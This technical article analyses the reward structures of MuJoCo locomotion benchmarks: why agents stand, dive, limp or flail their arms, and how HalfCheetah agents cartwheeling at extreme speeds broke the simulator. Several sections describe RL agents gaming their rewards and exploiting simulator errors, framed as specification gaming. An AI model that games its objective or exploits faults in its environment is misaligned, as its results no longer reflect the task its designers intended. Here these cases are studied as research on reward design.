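A body that stands for a full episode with almost no torque earns 1,000·b, where b is the healthy bonus. A body that moves at speed v and falls after T steps earns T·(w_f·v + b), ignoring control costs. Moving beats standing only if

v > (b / w_f) · (1,000/T − 1)

The factor in the second pair of brackets is 4 for a gait that falls after 200 steps. The table uses the version 5 defaults.

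| Task | Return for standing 1,000 steps | Speed needed if the gait falls after 200 steps | Distance covered before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 4 m/s | 6.4 m |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4 m/s | 6.4 m |
| Ant | 1,000 | 4 m/s | 40 m |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 16 m/s | 48 m |

Humanoid would have to run faster than any human sprinter. Ant needs more than 4 metres per second in practice, because running at half torque subtracts another point per step, which raises the required speed to 5 metres per second. HalfCheetah has no healthy bonus, so standing still earns it nothing.

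Most algorithms don't maximize this plain sum, however. They multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, and Duan and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a truncation, standing counts as an endless stream of bonuses, and the condition becomes

v > (b / w_f) · γᵀ / (1 − γᵀ)

With T = 200, a dive now beats standing still at only 0.15 metres per second for Hopper and 0.62 for Humanoid, because a fall 200 steps away hardly matters from the start of an episode. If the fall comes after 50 steps, the required speeds are 1.5 and 6.1 metres per second. Training can therefore favor a dive even when its undiscounted return is far below that of standing still. The agent still has a reason to avoid the fall if it can, because the fall matters more as it approaches.

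### Standing as a default and standing as a skill

The Ant can stand on its four legs without any torque. Random torques with a standard deviation of half the limit reduce its reward by about 0.9 points per step, nearly the whole healthy bonus. An untrained agent can recover almost all of that by applying less torque, which makes standing still easy to learn.

Hopper has to balance on one foot and keep its torso within about 11 degrees of upright, so even standing still is a skill. Duan and colleagues warn that a Hopper that doesn't learn a stable hop may get stuck diving forward. Their version of the task also had a bonus of 1 per step, but episodes lasted only 500 steps, so standing for a whole episode earned 500 points. Many of the agents they trained had not learned to do this. Averaged over training, DDPG earned 267 and the cross-entropy method, a form of random search, earned 63. A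 return of 63 means a typical episode lasted about 63 steps at most, unless the body moved backwards.

Duan and colleagues observed diving in the same benchmark, where REINFORCE's final Walker policies tended to jump forward and fall over. They suggest that the algorithm sometimes changes the policy too much in one update and then settles too early. The Walker had no healthy bonus, so a fall lost only the distance the body would otherwise have covered. REINFORCE averaged 507 points on this task, while TRPO averaged 1,194 with the same reward, so the dive was a poor local optimum.

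### Changing the bonus

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained TD3 with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step on the Walker2D task of PyBullet, another physics simulator. They ran ten seeds for each value and scored every policy without the bonus, so that a larger bonus could not inflate the result. The default value of 1 did much better than the other two. With no bonus, a basic walk was too hard to discover and the agents fell forward. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. The results are averaged learning curves, so it is unclear whether every seed behaved this way.

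The risk of falling explains the pattern. Suppose that trying to walk at speed v brings a probability p of falling at each step. Walking then earns a higher discounted return than standing if

p < ((1 − γ) / γ) · w_f · v / b

At 1 metre per second and γ = 0.99, with a survival bonus of 1, moving forward earns more than standing still only if the agent falls less than about once per 100 steps. With a bonus of 5, the limit is one fall per 500 steps, which is hard to achieve early in training. Without a bonus, any forward movement earns more than standing still, even if it soon ends in a fall.

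By the same calculation, standing earns more than walking in Gymnasium's Humanoid unless the agent can keep its falls to one in about 400 timesteps, or 6 seconds. But standing is hard for a humanoid too. Fujita and Maeda measured average PPO returns of 3,107 and 3,650 during training on Humanoid. Standing through an episode earns 5,000 points, so many of those episodes must have ended in falls. The random search of Mania and colleagues did learn to stand still for the bonus.

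Standing becomes easier when the policy controls joint angles instead of torques. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then computes each torque:

torque = −k_p · (angle − target angle) − k_d · (joint speed)

The joint behaves like a damped spring that pulls toward the target, so a policy can hold a standing pose by repeatedly sending the same target angles, and it earns the healthy bonus while it stands. Reda and colleagues found that this made their agents more likely to get stuck, especially in Walker2D. They avoided the problem by first training the walker for 180,000 steps from a wider range of starting poses.

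Reda and colleagues' experiment on termination concerned the time limit, and they did not vary the rule that ends an episode after a fall. Treating the time limit as a truncation improved TD3's results, most of all in Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than the other bodies.

A small change to the healthy bonus may also matter. Version 5 corrected an error that gave the bonus even for the step on which the robot fell. The error added only one bonus per episode, but the Farama Foundation says that correcting it led to faster learning.

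### Standing and falling in related tasks

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) used PPO to train a two-legged character and a humanoid of their own design. Without help, the characters typically learned to stand still or to fall slowly.

The reward settings may explain this. At each step, the two-legged character received a bonus of 4 points when learning to walk or 7 when learning to run, and lost 3 points for every metre per second by which it missed its target speed. The walking target was 1 metre per second, so standing still earned 4 − 3 = 1 point per step. The running target rose by 2 metres per second every second until it reached 5, so standing still earned points for the first 1.2 seconds and then lost them, eventually at 8 per step. A character that could not run did best by staying up briefly and then falling, which ended the episode. This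 calculation leaves out the penalties for torque and posture, which reduce the reward for standing.

Yu and colleagues solved the problem with virtual springs and dampers at the pelvis, which kept the character from falling sideways and pushed it forward. The training program weakened this support as the character improved. A character might keep its balance by standing still, so the test of progress also required a return of at least 70% of what the character had earned with full support.

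In *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling et al., 2019), a humanoid had to cross a series of randomly placed blocks. Ordinary PPO reached relatively high rewards, but the humanoid made no forward progress in any of five runs. It usually paused at the start or fell after one or two steps.

### Why the reward permits one-legged gaits

An agent that learns to move forward may still rely mostly on one leg. The reward has no term for symmetry, so an even gait earns no bonus, and the same limp earns the same reward on either leg.

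The control cost favors sharing the work between legs, because it grows with the square of the torque. Splitting one leg's torque equally between two legs halves the cost. For a leg at full torque, that saves 1.5 points per episode in Walker2d and about 32 in Humanoid, which is negligible next to typical returns. In Ant, spreading one leg's full torque equally over all four legs would save 750 points, so based on the reward alone, one-limb gaits should be less common there. The comparison assumes that the same total torque moves the body equally well.

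Training can also preserve an early preference for one leg, as with the HalfCheetah that pulls itself along with its front leg. A Walker2d policy has separate outputs for each leg, so improving the right leg's swing doesn't automatically improve the left's. Abdolhosseini and colleagues call this effect winner-take-all and cite earlier research on it.

The risk of falling makes the habit harder to break. A walker that limps at 2 metres per second earns about 3 points per step, which gives a discounted return of about 300. If using the other leg adds a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the agent loses an average of 0.3 points per step. To make up for this, it would have to move 0.3 metres per second faster right away, which is unlikely with an untrained leg.

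It isn't possible to tell from a Walker2d policy's return whether it uses both legs. Hopper reaches its reward threshold of 3,800 on one leg, at 2.8 metres per second. A Walker2d hopping at that speed would get the same return, which is within the range of 2,654 to 4,771 for ordinary Walker2d policies in the smoothness experiments. But Walker2d would have to carry its unused leg, so it might hop more slowly than Hopper.

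### Two measures of asymmetry

Abdolhosseini and colleagues write that gaits in the OpenAI Gym tasks often have noticeable asymmetries. To measure asymmetry in their own experiments, they used two indices. One comes from biomechanics and compares a quantity X for the right and left legs:

SI = 100 · 2|X_R − X_L| / (X_R + X_L)

Here X is the total size of the torques in a leg. The index is 0 if X is the same for both legs, 100 if it is three times as large for one leg as for the other, and 200 if it is zero for one leg. Yu and colleagues had used the same index earlier. It can hide asymmetry, because strong torque at the right hip can offset strong torque at the left knee.

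The other index compares the movements themselves. For each moment of the gait cycle, it takes the angle and speed of a right joint and of the matching left joint, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

PPI = (1/C) · min over s of Σ ( |q_R(t) − q_L(t+s)| + |u_R(t) − u_L(t+s)| )

C is the number of steps in a cycle, q is the angle and u is the speed. The shift s accounts for the legs normally moving half a cycle apart. An even walk scores 0.

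Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with four ways of encouraging symmetry:

- They added a mirrored copy of every recorded step to the training data.
- They added a mirror loss, which Yu and colleagues had introduced. It penalizes the squared difference between the policy's action in a state and the mirrored version of its action in the mirrored state.
- They let the policy control only half of each gait cycle and used its mirrored actions for the other half.
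- They built a network that always responds to a mirrored state with the mirrored action.

The table gives results for PyBullet's unmodified Walker2D and for Walker3D, a humanoid that walks to a series of targets. Each value is the median over ten strides, after the first two.

| Method | Walker2D torque index | Walker2D movement index | Walker3D torque index | Walker3D movement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
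| Ordinary PPO | 3.97 | 1.06 | 6.36 | 2.16 |
| Mirrored data | 3.77 | 0.39 | 7.57 | 1.61 |
| Mirror loss | 2.56 | 0.33 | 4.48 | 0.19 |
| Mirrored half-cycles | 3.77 | 0.57 | 2.55 | 0.30 |
| Symmetric network | 2.00 | 0.16 | 10.64 | 0.58 |

Ordinary PPO had not left one leg idle in Walker2D, since the total torques of the two legs differed by only about 4% (a torque index of 3.97). But the symmetry methods lowered the movement index by 46% to 85%, which shows that the legs moved quite differently under ordinary PPO. Equal torque does not rule out a limp, because holding a leg stiffly off the ground can take as much torque as pushing with it.

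Neither index measures which foot drives the body, but recording the horizontal force on each foot would show this. At a steady speed, the forward and backward pushes from the ground cancel over a full gait cycle. In an even walk, they also cancel for each foot separately. If the body drags one foot, that foot receives a net backward push and the other receives a net forward push. In a one-legged hop, one foot receives almost no force.

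### Whether a symmetric gait scores higher

On Walker2D, another version of the symmetric network clearly outscored every other method, including ordinary PPO, and its movement index was only 0.16. This suggests that the uneven gait was a local optimum. But the symmetric network in the table scored lower with the same index, so the network's design may have mattered more than symmetry. On Walker3D, ordinary PPO ended with a higher return than all the symmetric methods, despite having the most uneven movement. Either the reward favored an uneven gait there, or the symmetry methods made learning harder.

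Yu and colleagues are more positive about symmetry. Without the mirror loss, their characters usually moved asymmetrically and learned notably more slowly, especially when running. But Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that the loss helped in those experiments only when combined with the physical support. Without the support, it did not significantly improve on ordinary PPO, and in one case it made learning worse for the humanoid. In their own experiments, enforcing symmetry had no consistent effect on learning speed.

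A symmetric policy can also produce a strange gait. If a body starts in a perfectly symmetric pose, the policy has to send both legs the same torques, so the next pose is symmetric too and the legs can never start to alternate. Abdolhosseini and colleagues occasionally saw their characters settle into a two-footed hop for this reason, and they recommend adding random variation to the starting pose. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) reports synchronized hopping in a humanoid parkour task and penalizes the policy when its action vectors for the left and right legs point in similar directions while the body moves.

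A symmetric policy that avoids hopping can still keep the same foot in front throughout if it starts that way. Asymmetry alone is a poor sign of an unnatural gait, since a galloping horse moves its left and right legs differently.

### The uneven feet of older Walker2d versions

Version 5 of Walker2d raised the right foot's friction from 0.9 to 1.9, matching the left foot. According to the Farama Foundation, the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. The foundation doesn't mention limping in its description of the change.

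The difference in friction could plausibly encourage a limp. If these values apply directly at the contact with the floor, a foot that carries the whole body can accelerate it by at most the friction value times gravity, which is 18.6 metres per second squared for the left foot and 8.8 for the right. The left foot can push off about twice as hard and the right is easier to drag, so older versions of the walker would probably drive themselves with the left leg and slide on the right.

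None of the studies discussed here tests this prediction. A researcher could train 20 policies on version 4 with different random seeds and count how many rely mainly on the left leg. If friction made no difference, 15 or more would favor the left leg only about 2% of the time. If the prediction is right, repeating the experiment on version 5 should give a roughly even split.

Friction can't be the only cause of uneven gaits. Yu and colleagues observe that agents with perfectly symmetric bodies often move asymmetrically.

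### Which one-limb gaits have a primary source

The documented cases mostly concern asymmetry in general, while the more specific stories about dragging a leg have little behind them.

| Claim | Source and algorithm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid hops on one leg | Mania and colleagues, random search | the paper names the gait but gives no count or return |
| Walker2D moves its legs unevenly | Abdolhosseini and colleagues, PPO | measurements, video and code, but in PyBullet |
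| Two-legged characters move unevenly | Yu and colleagues, PPO | video and images, but for different bodies in another simulator |
| Walker2d drags or slides on one leg | no primary source among these studies | none |
| Ant pulls itself along with one limb | no primary source among these studies | none |
| Humanoid drags one leg | no primary source among these studies | none |

The reward permits all the gaits in the last three rows, but that doesn't show that any trained agent has used them. They are best treated as anecdotal until someone links them to a specific algorithm and task version and provides a video.

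## Flailing arms and odd postures in Humanoid

Footage of flailing arms is better known than footage of dragged legs. In July 2017, DeepMind released a video of a simulated humanoid that runs and jumps over obstacles while its arms swing wildly or stay above its head. The video accompanied *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, by Nicolas Heess and colleagues. The humanoid in the video has 21 motors, compared with 17 in the Gymnasium version, and a different reward.

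### DeepMind's humanoid and its reward

The researchers trained the humanoid with a distributed version of PPO. Many workers run the current policy in parallel, and each computes a change to the policy's parameters. The program averages these changes and applies them to a shared policy. A penalty limits how far each update moves the policy. It increases after an update that changes the policy too much and decreases after one that changes it too little.

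The humanoid had to cross courses with gaps, hurdles, slalom walls or uneven ground, and every episode used a new course. At each step, its reward was

r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005·(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05·y² − 0.02·(u₁² + … + u₂₁²) + 0.02

Here v_x is the speed along the track, v_y is the sideways speed, y is the distance from the center of the track, and u₁ to u₂₁ are the motor commands. The speed limit v_max was usually 4 metres per second.

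A humanoid running at 4 metres per second along the center earns 3.94 points per step before the torque penalty. At 5 metres per second it earns slightly less, because the reward for forward speed is capped while the speed penalty keeps rising. The bonus for staying up is worth only 0.02 metres per second of speed. The healthy bonus in Gymnasium's Humanoid is worth 4 metres per second, so standing still is much less attractive in DeepMind's version.

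The reward has no posture term, although the researchers gave their two-legged walker and their four-legged body a little extra for keeping the torso upright. The humanoid's posture mattered only through the termination rule, and they tried two versions:

- The episode ends when the distance between head and feet falls below 0.9 metres.
- The episode ends when the distance between head and ground falls below 1.1 metres.

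Both rules allow a crouch or a lean, and neither restricts the arms. If the first rule measures distance in a straight line, even a humanoid stretched out on the ground would satisfy it.

The torque penalty applies to the arms but is small. The table assumes that commands lie between −1 and 1 and that six motors drive the arms, as in Gymnasium's Humanoid.

| Torque at all six arm motors | Penalty per step | Share of the reward at 4 m/s |
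|---|---|---|
| 10% of the limit | 0.0012 | 0.03% |
| 50% of the limit | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 100% of the limit | 0.12 | 3% |

The penalty for moving the arms is similarly small in Gymnasium's Humanoid. Full torque at all six arm motors reduces the reward by 0.096 points per step, about as much as the agent earns from 0.08 metres per second of speed.

### What the researchers wrote and what viewers saw

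Heess and his co-authors write that the humanoid is prone to exploit redundancies in the task or get stuck in local optima, which leads to "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". On each terrain, they also obtained several agents that performed well and moved in a visually pleasing way. Their paper doesn't discuss the arms, and their video shows only a selection of solutions, including some less appealing ones, so viewers can't tell from it how often the arms flailed.

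In DeepMind's equally general announcement, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) write that the movements often do not look human-like because they have to emerge from scratch.

The descriptions of the arms come from people who watched the video. According to Science Space & Robots' *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* (2017), the legs move in a familiar way while the arms flail in the air or stay over the head. It also notes that the humanoid never uses its arms to pull itself over a barrier. New Rising Media's *Google DeepMind AI Learns Parkour* compares the figure to an inflatable tube man.

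Viewers suggested explanations in MetaFilter's *Maybe Don't Force Your Rapidly Developing AI to Play QWOP?* (2017), a discussion thread about the video. Three of their guesses can be checked against the paper or with a simple calculation:

- **Effort costs nothing.** This is wrong, although the cost is low. A commenter in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk* also thought that the humanoid needed an energy constraint, but the reward already included the torque penalty.
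- **The arms work like whiskers that detect walls.** This is unlikely. The humanoid has contact sensors on its feet and legs, and it receives a map of the terrain up to 5.6 metres ahead. It could still notice a collision from a sudden change in an arm's joint angles.
- **The simulation has no air resistance.** Adding air resistance would make little difference. At 4 metres per second, air pushes back on two outstretched arms with a force of roughly 1 newton, about the weight of an apple.

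Other viewers suggested that the arms help with balance, hang limp, or still move as they did early in training. Checking these guesses would require experiments.

### How common such movements are

Researchers in computer animation soon cited the same video. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained characters to imitate recorded human movements. They write that controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning show severe artifacts, including unnecessary upper-body motion, peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture. *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), a Robohub blog post about the project, lists jittering, asymmetric gaits and excessive limb movement as frequent artifacts.

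These statements are weak evidence of how common the movements are. Peng and colleagues do not report the number of runs or seeds, or any measurement of limb movement. They cite DeepMind's paper and video as their example of severe artifacts, so their description and the press reports are based on the same footage. The word "often" reflects the experience of four specialists, who had a reason to emphasize the problem because DeepMimic was their solution to it.

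Of the other two artifacts on the list, several groups have measured jitter, and Abdolhosseini and colleagues measured asymmetry. There seems to be no comparable measurement of excessive arm movement. A simple one would compare the share of the humanoid's kinetic energy that is in its arms with the share for a person running at the same speed.

### Possible causes

Moving the arms incurs only a small penalty, which can explain why useless movements persist but not why they start. With a quadratic penalty, the best torque for a motor that has no effect on progress is zero. A perfectly trained policy would therefore let useless arms go limp and swing passively as the body moved. Limp arms would not stay above the head unless a joint limit or spring held them there.

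Training may stop long before the policy learns to relax its arms. Moving them at half torque reduces the reward by less than 1%, while one stumble at a hurdle can lose many steps of progress. That variation can easily hide the benefit of relaxing the arms.

**The arms cancel the twisting of the trunk.** A swinging leg gives the body angular momentum about the vertical axis. The total is the sum of three parts:

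k_total = k_trunk + k_legs + k_arms

While the body is on the ground, only a twisting force at the feet can change its total angular momentum about the vertical axis. If the arms swing against the legs, their angular momenta partly cancel, so the trunk turns less and the foot needs less grip to avoid slipping. Holding the arms overhead could also help with balance, because placing mass farther from the foot makes the body tip over more slowly.

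When a Humanoid's arm stays overhead or pumps rhythmically, the movement must come mainly from the network's mean output rather than from exploration noise. PPO's noise changes at every step, so it would make a heavy arm tremble rather than swing widely.

The arm movements are more plausibly a leftover habit. When a jump succeeds, PPO makes the whole action more likely, including whatever the arms were doing, so an arm movement that contributed nothing can become part of the gait.

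An unrealistic body model can encourage flailing. If commands lie between −1 and 1, the torque penalty depends on the fraction of its maximum torque that a motor uses, not on the torque itself. Doubling the strength of an arm motor halves the command needed for a given movement and cuts the penalty to a quarter. A simulated body with unrealistically strong arms can therefore wave them with almost no penalty, and it never gets tired. Robohub also attributes unnatural behavior to crude body models, but warns that realistic models are hard to build and may still move unnaturally.

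Several of these causes could act together. For example, a movement learned early in training may persist because the reward penalizes it only slightly. The table shows which results would distinguish the causes.

| Cause | Effect of retraining with fixed arms | Another result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Movement is cheap | return hardly changes | a higher penalty on arm torque calms the arms without slowing the body |
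| Arms cancel twisting | body runs slower or falls more often | the arms' angular momentum opposes the legs' in each stride |
| Exploration noise | return hardly changes | the movement disappears when the policy uses its mean actions |
| Early habit | return hardly changes | the arms move differently with each seed |
| Arm motors are too strong | return hardly changes if the arms are useless | weaker motors calm the arms |

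Retraining is important here. Holding the arms still under a finished policy could make the body fall only because the legs had learned to compensate for the arm movements.

Retraining with nearly weightless arms would be a more informative test than retraining with heavier ones. Such light arms could not help the humanoid balance, so if they still flailed, balance could not be the reason. Heavier arms would probably swing less whatever the cause, because a given torque moves them more slowly and they need less movement to cancel the same rotation.

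### Tests with fixed arms and higher penalties

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* reports no experiment on the humanoid's arms. The closest test uses a different body and reward. In *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lee, Jeon and Kim trained a 24.9-kilogram robot with 5.7 kilograms of its mass in its arms. Separate policies, each with its own reward, control the legs and the arms. The arm policy is rewarded for keeping the body's vertical angular momentum close to a target and for damping rotation about the horizontal axes.

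They compared three versions over ten walking steps in simulation and measured the twisting moment between the foot and the ground:

- With the angular-momentum rewards, the moment had the lowest peak and varied least. The arms and legs rotated in opposite directions and largely canceled each other.
- With fixed arms, the moment was larger.
- With free arms but no angular-momentum reward, the moment was the largest of all.

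In a separate test, the researchers applied sudden torques of up to 15 newton-metres to the robot's body. The version with angular-momentum rewards recovered about 23% better than the version with fixed arms. Arms can therefore help with balance, but being able to move them isn't enough on its own.

The third version provides limited evidence about DeepMind's humanoid because its arms were trained with a different kind of reward. Lee, Jeon and Kim removed the angular-momentum terms from the arm policy's reward, and the only other terms they describe for it are regularization terms that restrain arm motion. The arm policy therefore seems to have received no direct reward for helping the robot walk. DeepMind's humanoid has one policy and one reward for the whole body, so an arm movement that prevents a fall increases the return. A fairer comparison would train a single policy on forward progress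 twice, once with free arms and once with fixed ones.

Higher effort penalties have had mixed success. Peng and colleagues write that such penalties require considerable human insight and often bring only modest improvements, but they give no figures for the arms. Seo and colleagues removed FastTD3's abrupt arm movements by designing a reward with stronger penalties for it, but it is unclear which penalty was responsible.

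### Whether an odd gait is a wrong one

The flailing is arguably not a failure, since the reward was for progress and the humanoid crossed the terrain. The researchers wanted to see whether complex skills would emerge from a simple reward, and they deliberately did not adjust it to produce a particular style of movement. Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the flailing would be specification gaming only if the intended outcome included human-like arm movement.

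It isn't clear whether Heess and colleagues meant their paper to produce natural movement. They present it as one of three that sought "flexible and natural behaviours", but they did not reward natural movement in it. A second paper used motion capture to produce human-like movement.

Human arm movement may also be a poor standard for judging the Humanoid's. Lee, Jeon and Kim note that the role of arm swing in humans remains unclear, and one proposed benefit is that it saves energy. Because the simulated body never tires, it benefits less from moving its arms as a person does.

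The reply fails if the flailing lowers the return. The researchers do not say whether the seeds that performed worse also flailed more, which would suggest a local optimum. A first check would be to compare returns across runs sorted by arm movement, although a poor gait could also cause flailing as the arms move to balance the body.

On a real robot, needless arm movements use energy and can hit people or objects, so a designer has practical reasons to restrain the arms regardless of how the gait looks.

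### Arm swing in recent humanoid work

Recent projects still ask for arm swing explicitly. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a Unitree G1 to stand, walk and run, and included this reward:

R = −L_total² − 0.4·(L_left − L_right)²

L_total, L_left and L_right are the angular momenta of the whole body, the left arm and the right arm about the vertical axis. The first term favors arms that cancel the rotation of the legs. The second favors alternating arms, because a left arm swinging back turns the body in the same direction as a right arm swinging forward. With this reward, the arms and legs canceled most of each other's rotation in simulation. The researchers did not report a version without it, so their experiment doesn't show that the reward was necessary.

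Motion data is the other common remedy. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recorded human movement to suppress erratic behavior in walking. They left it out for running and jumping because it restricted those movements too much. Their robot's 12 motors are all in its legs, so the result doesn't extend to arm swing.

Earlier work cited by Peng, Bao and Zhou provides at least one counterexample, in which a real humanoid's arms came to swing opposite its legs as a side effect of minimizing energy, with no specific reward for arm swing.

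## Cartwheels, numerical overflow and launches

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found HalfCheetah agents that cartwheeled continuously and reached returns of around 50,000. Some went so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical overflow, an error caused by a number too large for the computer to store. HalfCheetah moves only in a vertical plane, so the cartwheels are really somersaults and the body cannot topple sideways.

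This is the best-documented candidate for a simulator exploit in the five tasks. Whether it is an exploit depends on where the speed came from, and the researchers themselves give conflicting accounts of that.

### The planner and its settings

The agents used PETS (Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling), a method that plans with a learned model:

1. The agent acts randomly for one episode and records what happens.
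2. Several neural networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state. Each network outputs a range of likely values, and differences between networks show where the data are thin.
3. Before each action, the planner draws a few hundred random action sequences and uses the networks to predict the total reward of each.
4. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. This procedure is the cross-entropy method.
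5. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again.
6. After each episode, the networks train again on all the data so far.

The planner has no access to the simulator's equations, so it can account for a physics error in its plans only after the agent has encountered the error and the networks have learned to predict its effects.

PETS has many settings that a researcher has to choose. Zhang and colleagues tuned three that control how the networks train (such as the learning rate) and five that control the planner. One of the five is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Its default is 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds in HalfCheetah. They compared four tuning methods:

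- Random search trains 40 agents with randomly chosen settings for 300 episodes each.
- Hyperband starts many agents with random settings on short runs and repeatedly continues only the best third, up to 300 episodes.
- Population-based training (PBT) trains 40 agents side by side. Every five episodes, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20% and changes the copies' settings.
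- PBT with backtracking also saves the best agents found so far and later uses them to replace agents that are doing badly.

Each method had a budget of about 12,000 episodes of 1,000 steps on version 3 of HalfCheetah, or roughly a week of simulated running.

### Returns and overflows

The table shows HalfCheetah scores averaged over the five best agents from a search. They are approximate because Zhang and colleagues report most of them only as curves.

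| Settings tuned | Scores reached | Average speed | Overflow marked on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network training | about 50,000 with PBT | about 50 m/s | four times |
| Planner | up to about 25,000 | up to about 25 m/s | no |
| Both together | up to about 40,000 | up to about 40 m/s | once |

An average speed of 50 metres per second is 180 kilometres per hour, and the body would cover 2.5 kilometres in a 50-second episode. Each episode starts near rest, so the top speed must be higher than the average. If the speed grew steadily, it would reach 100 metres per second by the end.

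Zhang and colleagues don't say how many runs ended in overflow, but they stopped drawing a curve once the error had ended training for a third of its agents, so it was not a one-off. The four marks for network training suggest that all four tuning methods ran into the error. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the settings tried by random search and Hyperband produced returns close to zero. The rule for ending a curve may have worked differently for those two methods.

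The PBT failures are also correlated, because PBT copies an agent's networks, settings and training data. One agent that discovers rolling can pass it on to much of the population. Tuning network training without copying the data reduced performance by 75%.

New training runs with the best settings from each search are better evidence that the result is repeatable. Some of those runs also overflowed, and the best returns were about ten times those from the default settings that human experts had chosen.

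### From stumbling to rolling

Rolling seems to develop from falls. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner's settings, population-based training (PBT) with backtracking reliably produced a fast running gait with a return of around 10,000, but no agents learned to roll. The researchers explain that a stumble lowers the return, so backtracking replaced stumbling agents before they could turn the stumble into a roll.

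*GEP-PG* reports that a cheetah that runs too fast falls, and its return drops sharply. The rolling agents found much higher returns beyond this drop, so it isn't the limit of what the task allows, though it looks like one. An algorithm that always backs away from the drop never reaches those returns.

The planning horizon had a similar effect. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents that differed only in how far ahead they planned. Those with short horizons did well in the first ten episodes but never learned the higher-scoring gaits, probably because a quarter-second plan includes only the reward lost by falling, while a two-second plan may also include the roll that follows.

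Rolling has a mechanical advantage over running. The motors must reverse the swing of a running leg during every stride, while a rolling body keeps turning in the same direction and needs energy mainly to speed up and to replace what it loses when it hits the ground. A moderately fast roll is therefore possible even when the simulated physics is accurate.

### Whether the speed or the error came first

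Zhang and colleagues give differing accounts of whether the cheetah's extreme speed causes the simulator error or results from it. They write in the main text that the cartwheeling cheetah builds up far more speed than a running one, and that some runs are so fast that the simulator breaks. In a figure caption, they write that their algorithm discovered a bug that lets the forward speed go "up to infinity" and breaks the simulation.

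*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the same work by Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), supports the main text. It says that chained cartwheels build up so much speed that "the simulator can't keep up and breaks". Nathan Lambert later used the case to introduce simulator exploitation in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, and that use fits the caption better. None of the three texts includes a measurement that would show whether the main text or the caption is right.

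Whether the cartwheels are physically sound affects how to interpret every other HalfCheetah score. If they are, the reward favors rolling, and upright running with a return of 10,000 is a poor local optimum. If their speed comes from a simulation error, fast running may still be the best gait the intended task allows. Lambert and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms have unexplored potential, but for HalfCheetah this holds only if the cartwheels are physically sound.

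The overflow earns the agent no reward because it stops both the episode and the agent's training. An exploit would have to occur in the steps before the failure, where an error might add speed that the reward counts as progress.

Lambert and colleagues give an example of the simulator's warning, issued when an infinite, undefined or extremely large value in QACC at DOF 0 made the simulation unstable 40.42 seconds into the episode.

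QACC is the list of accelerations, with one entry for each degree of freedom (DOF), a direction in which the body or a joint can move. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the simulator calculates these accelerations from the current state and the motor commands, then uses them to advance the speeds and positions by one step. An acceleration that is infinite or not a number would make every later state invalid. In HalfCheetah, DOF 0, the first entry, is the body's forward motion, but the error could have started at any joint because the parts are linked.

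A failure at 40.42 seconds falls in the 809th of the episode's 1,000 control steps, which is consistent with a gradual build-up of speed. But small errors at each impact could also cause a gradual build-up, and the exact time may mean little because Lambert and colleagues introduce the message as "something akin to" what appears in the log.

The planner search provides better evidence. Its rolling agents scored far higher than its running ones, and the plot marks no overflow, so agents can apparently roll faster than they run without causing an overflow. This favors the main text's account, at least up to about 25 metres per second.

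At higher speeds, the simulation's step size becomes a problem. The table shows how far HalfCheetah moves in one simulation step (0.01 seconds) and how far it turns between actions (0.05 seconds) if it rolls without slipping, like a wheel with a radius of half a metre.

| Speed | Distance per simulation step | Rotation per simulation step | Rotation per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.1 m | 11° | 57° |
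| 25 m/s | 0.25 m | 29° | 143° |
| 50 m/s | 0.5 m | 57° | 286° |
| 100 m/s | 1 m | 115° | 573° |

Suppose a foot touches the ground only in the lowest 5 centimetres of its circle, or about 52 degrees of each turn. At 10 metres per second, contact lasts four or five simulation steps. At 50 metres per second, it lasts one step at most, and sometimes none because the foot passes the ground between two steps. The agent also chooses barely more than one action per turn at that speed, so it can't time a push to the moment a foot lands. It therefore seems unlikely that the agent could keep gaining speed through well-timed pushes alone.

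The most plausible explanation therefore combines both accounts. The cartwheels probably began as a physically valid movement that was faster than running. Somewhere between 25 and 50 metres per second, the simulated contacts became too coarse to trust, so a return of 50,000 should not count as a valid speed record. It is unclear whether the errors increased the speed or only ended the run, since a badly calculated impact can slow a body down as easily as speed it up.

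### An energy balance for HalfCheetah

Energy could decide the question. The total energy E of the simulated body is

E = kinetic energy of all parts + gravitational energy + energy stored in joint springs

The motors are the only source of energy. Friction, damping and impacts with a fixed floor can only remove it. Between any two moments, a sound simulation must therefore satisfy

E_later − E_earlier ≤ W

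where W is the work done by the motors. HalfCheetah's torques stay constant during each control step, so the work over one step is

W = τ₁·Δq₁ + τ₂·Δq₂ + … + τ₆·Δq₆

Here τᵢ is the torque at joint i in newton-metres, and Δqᵢ is the change in that joint's angle in radians. If E rises by more than the summed work, the simulator has created energy.

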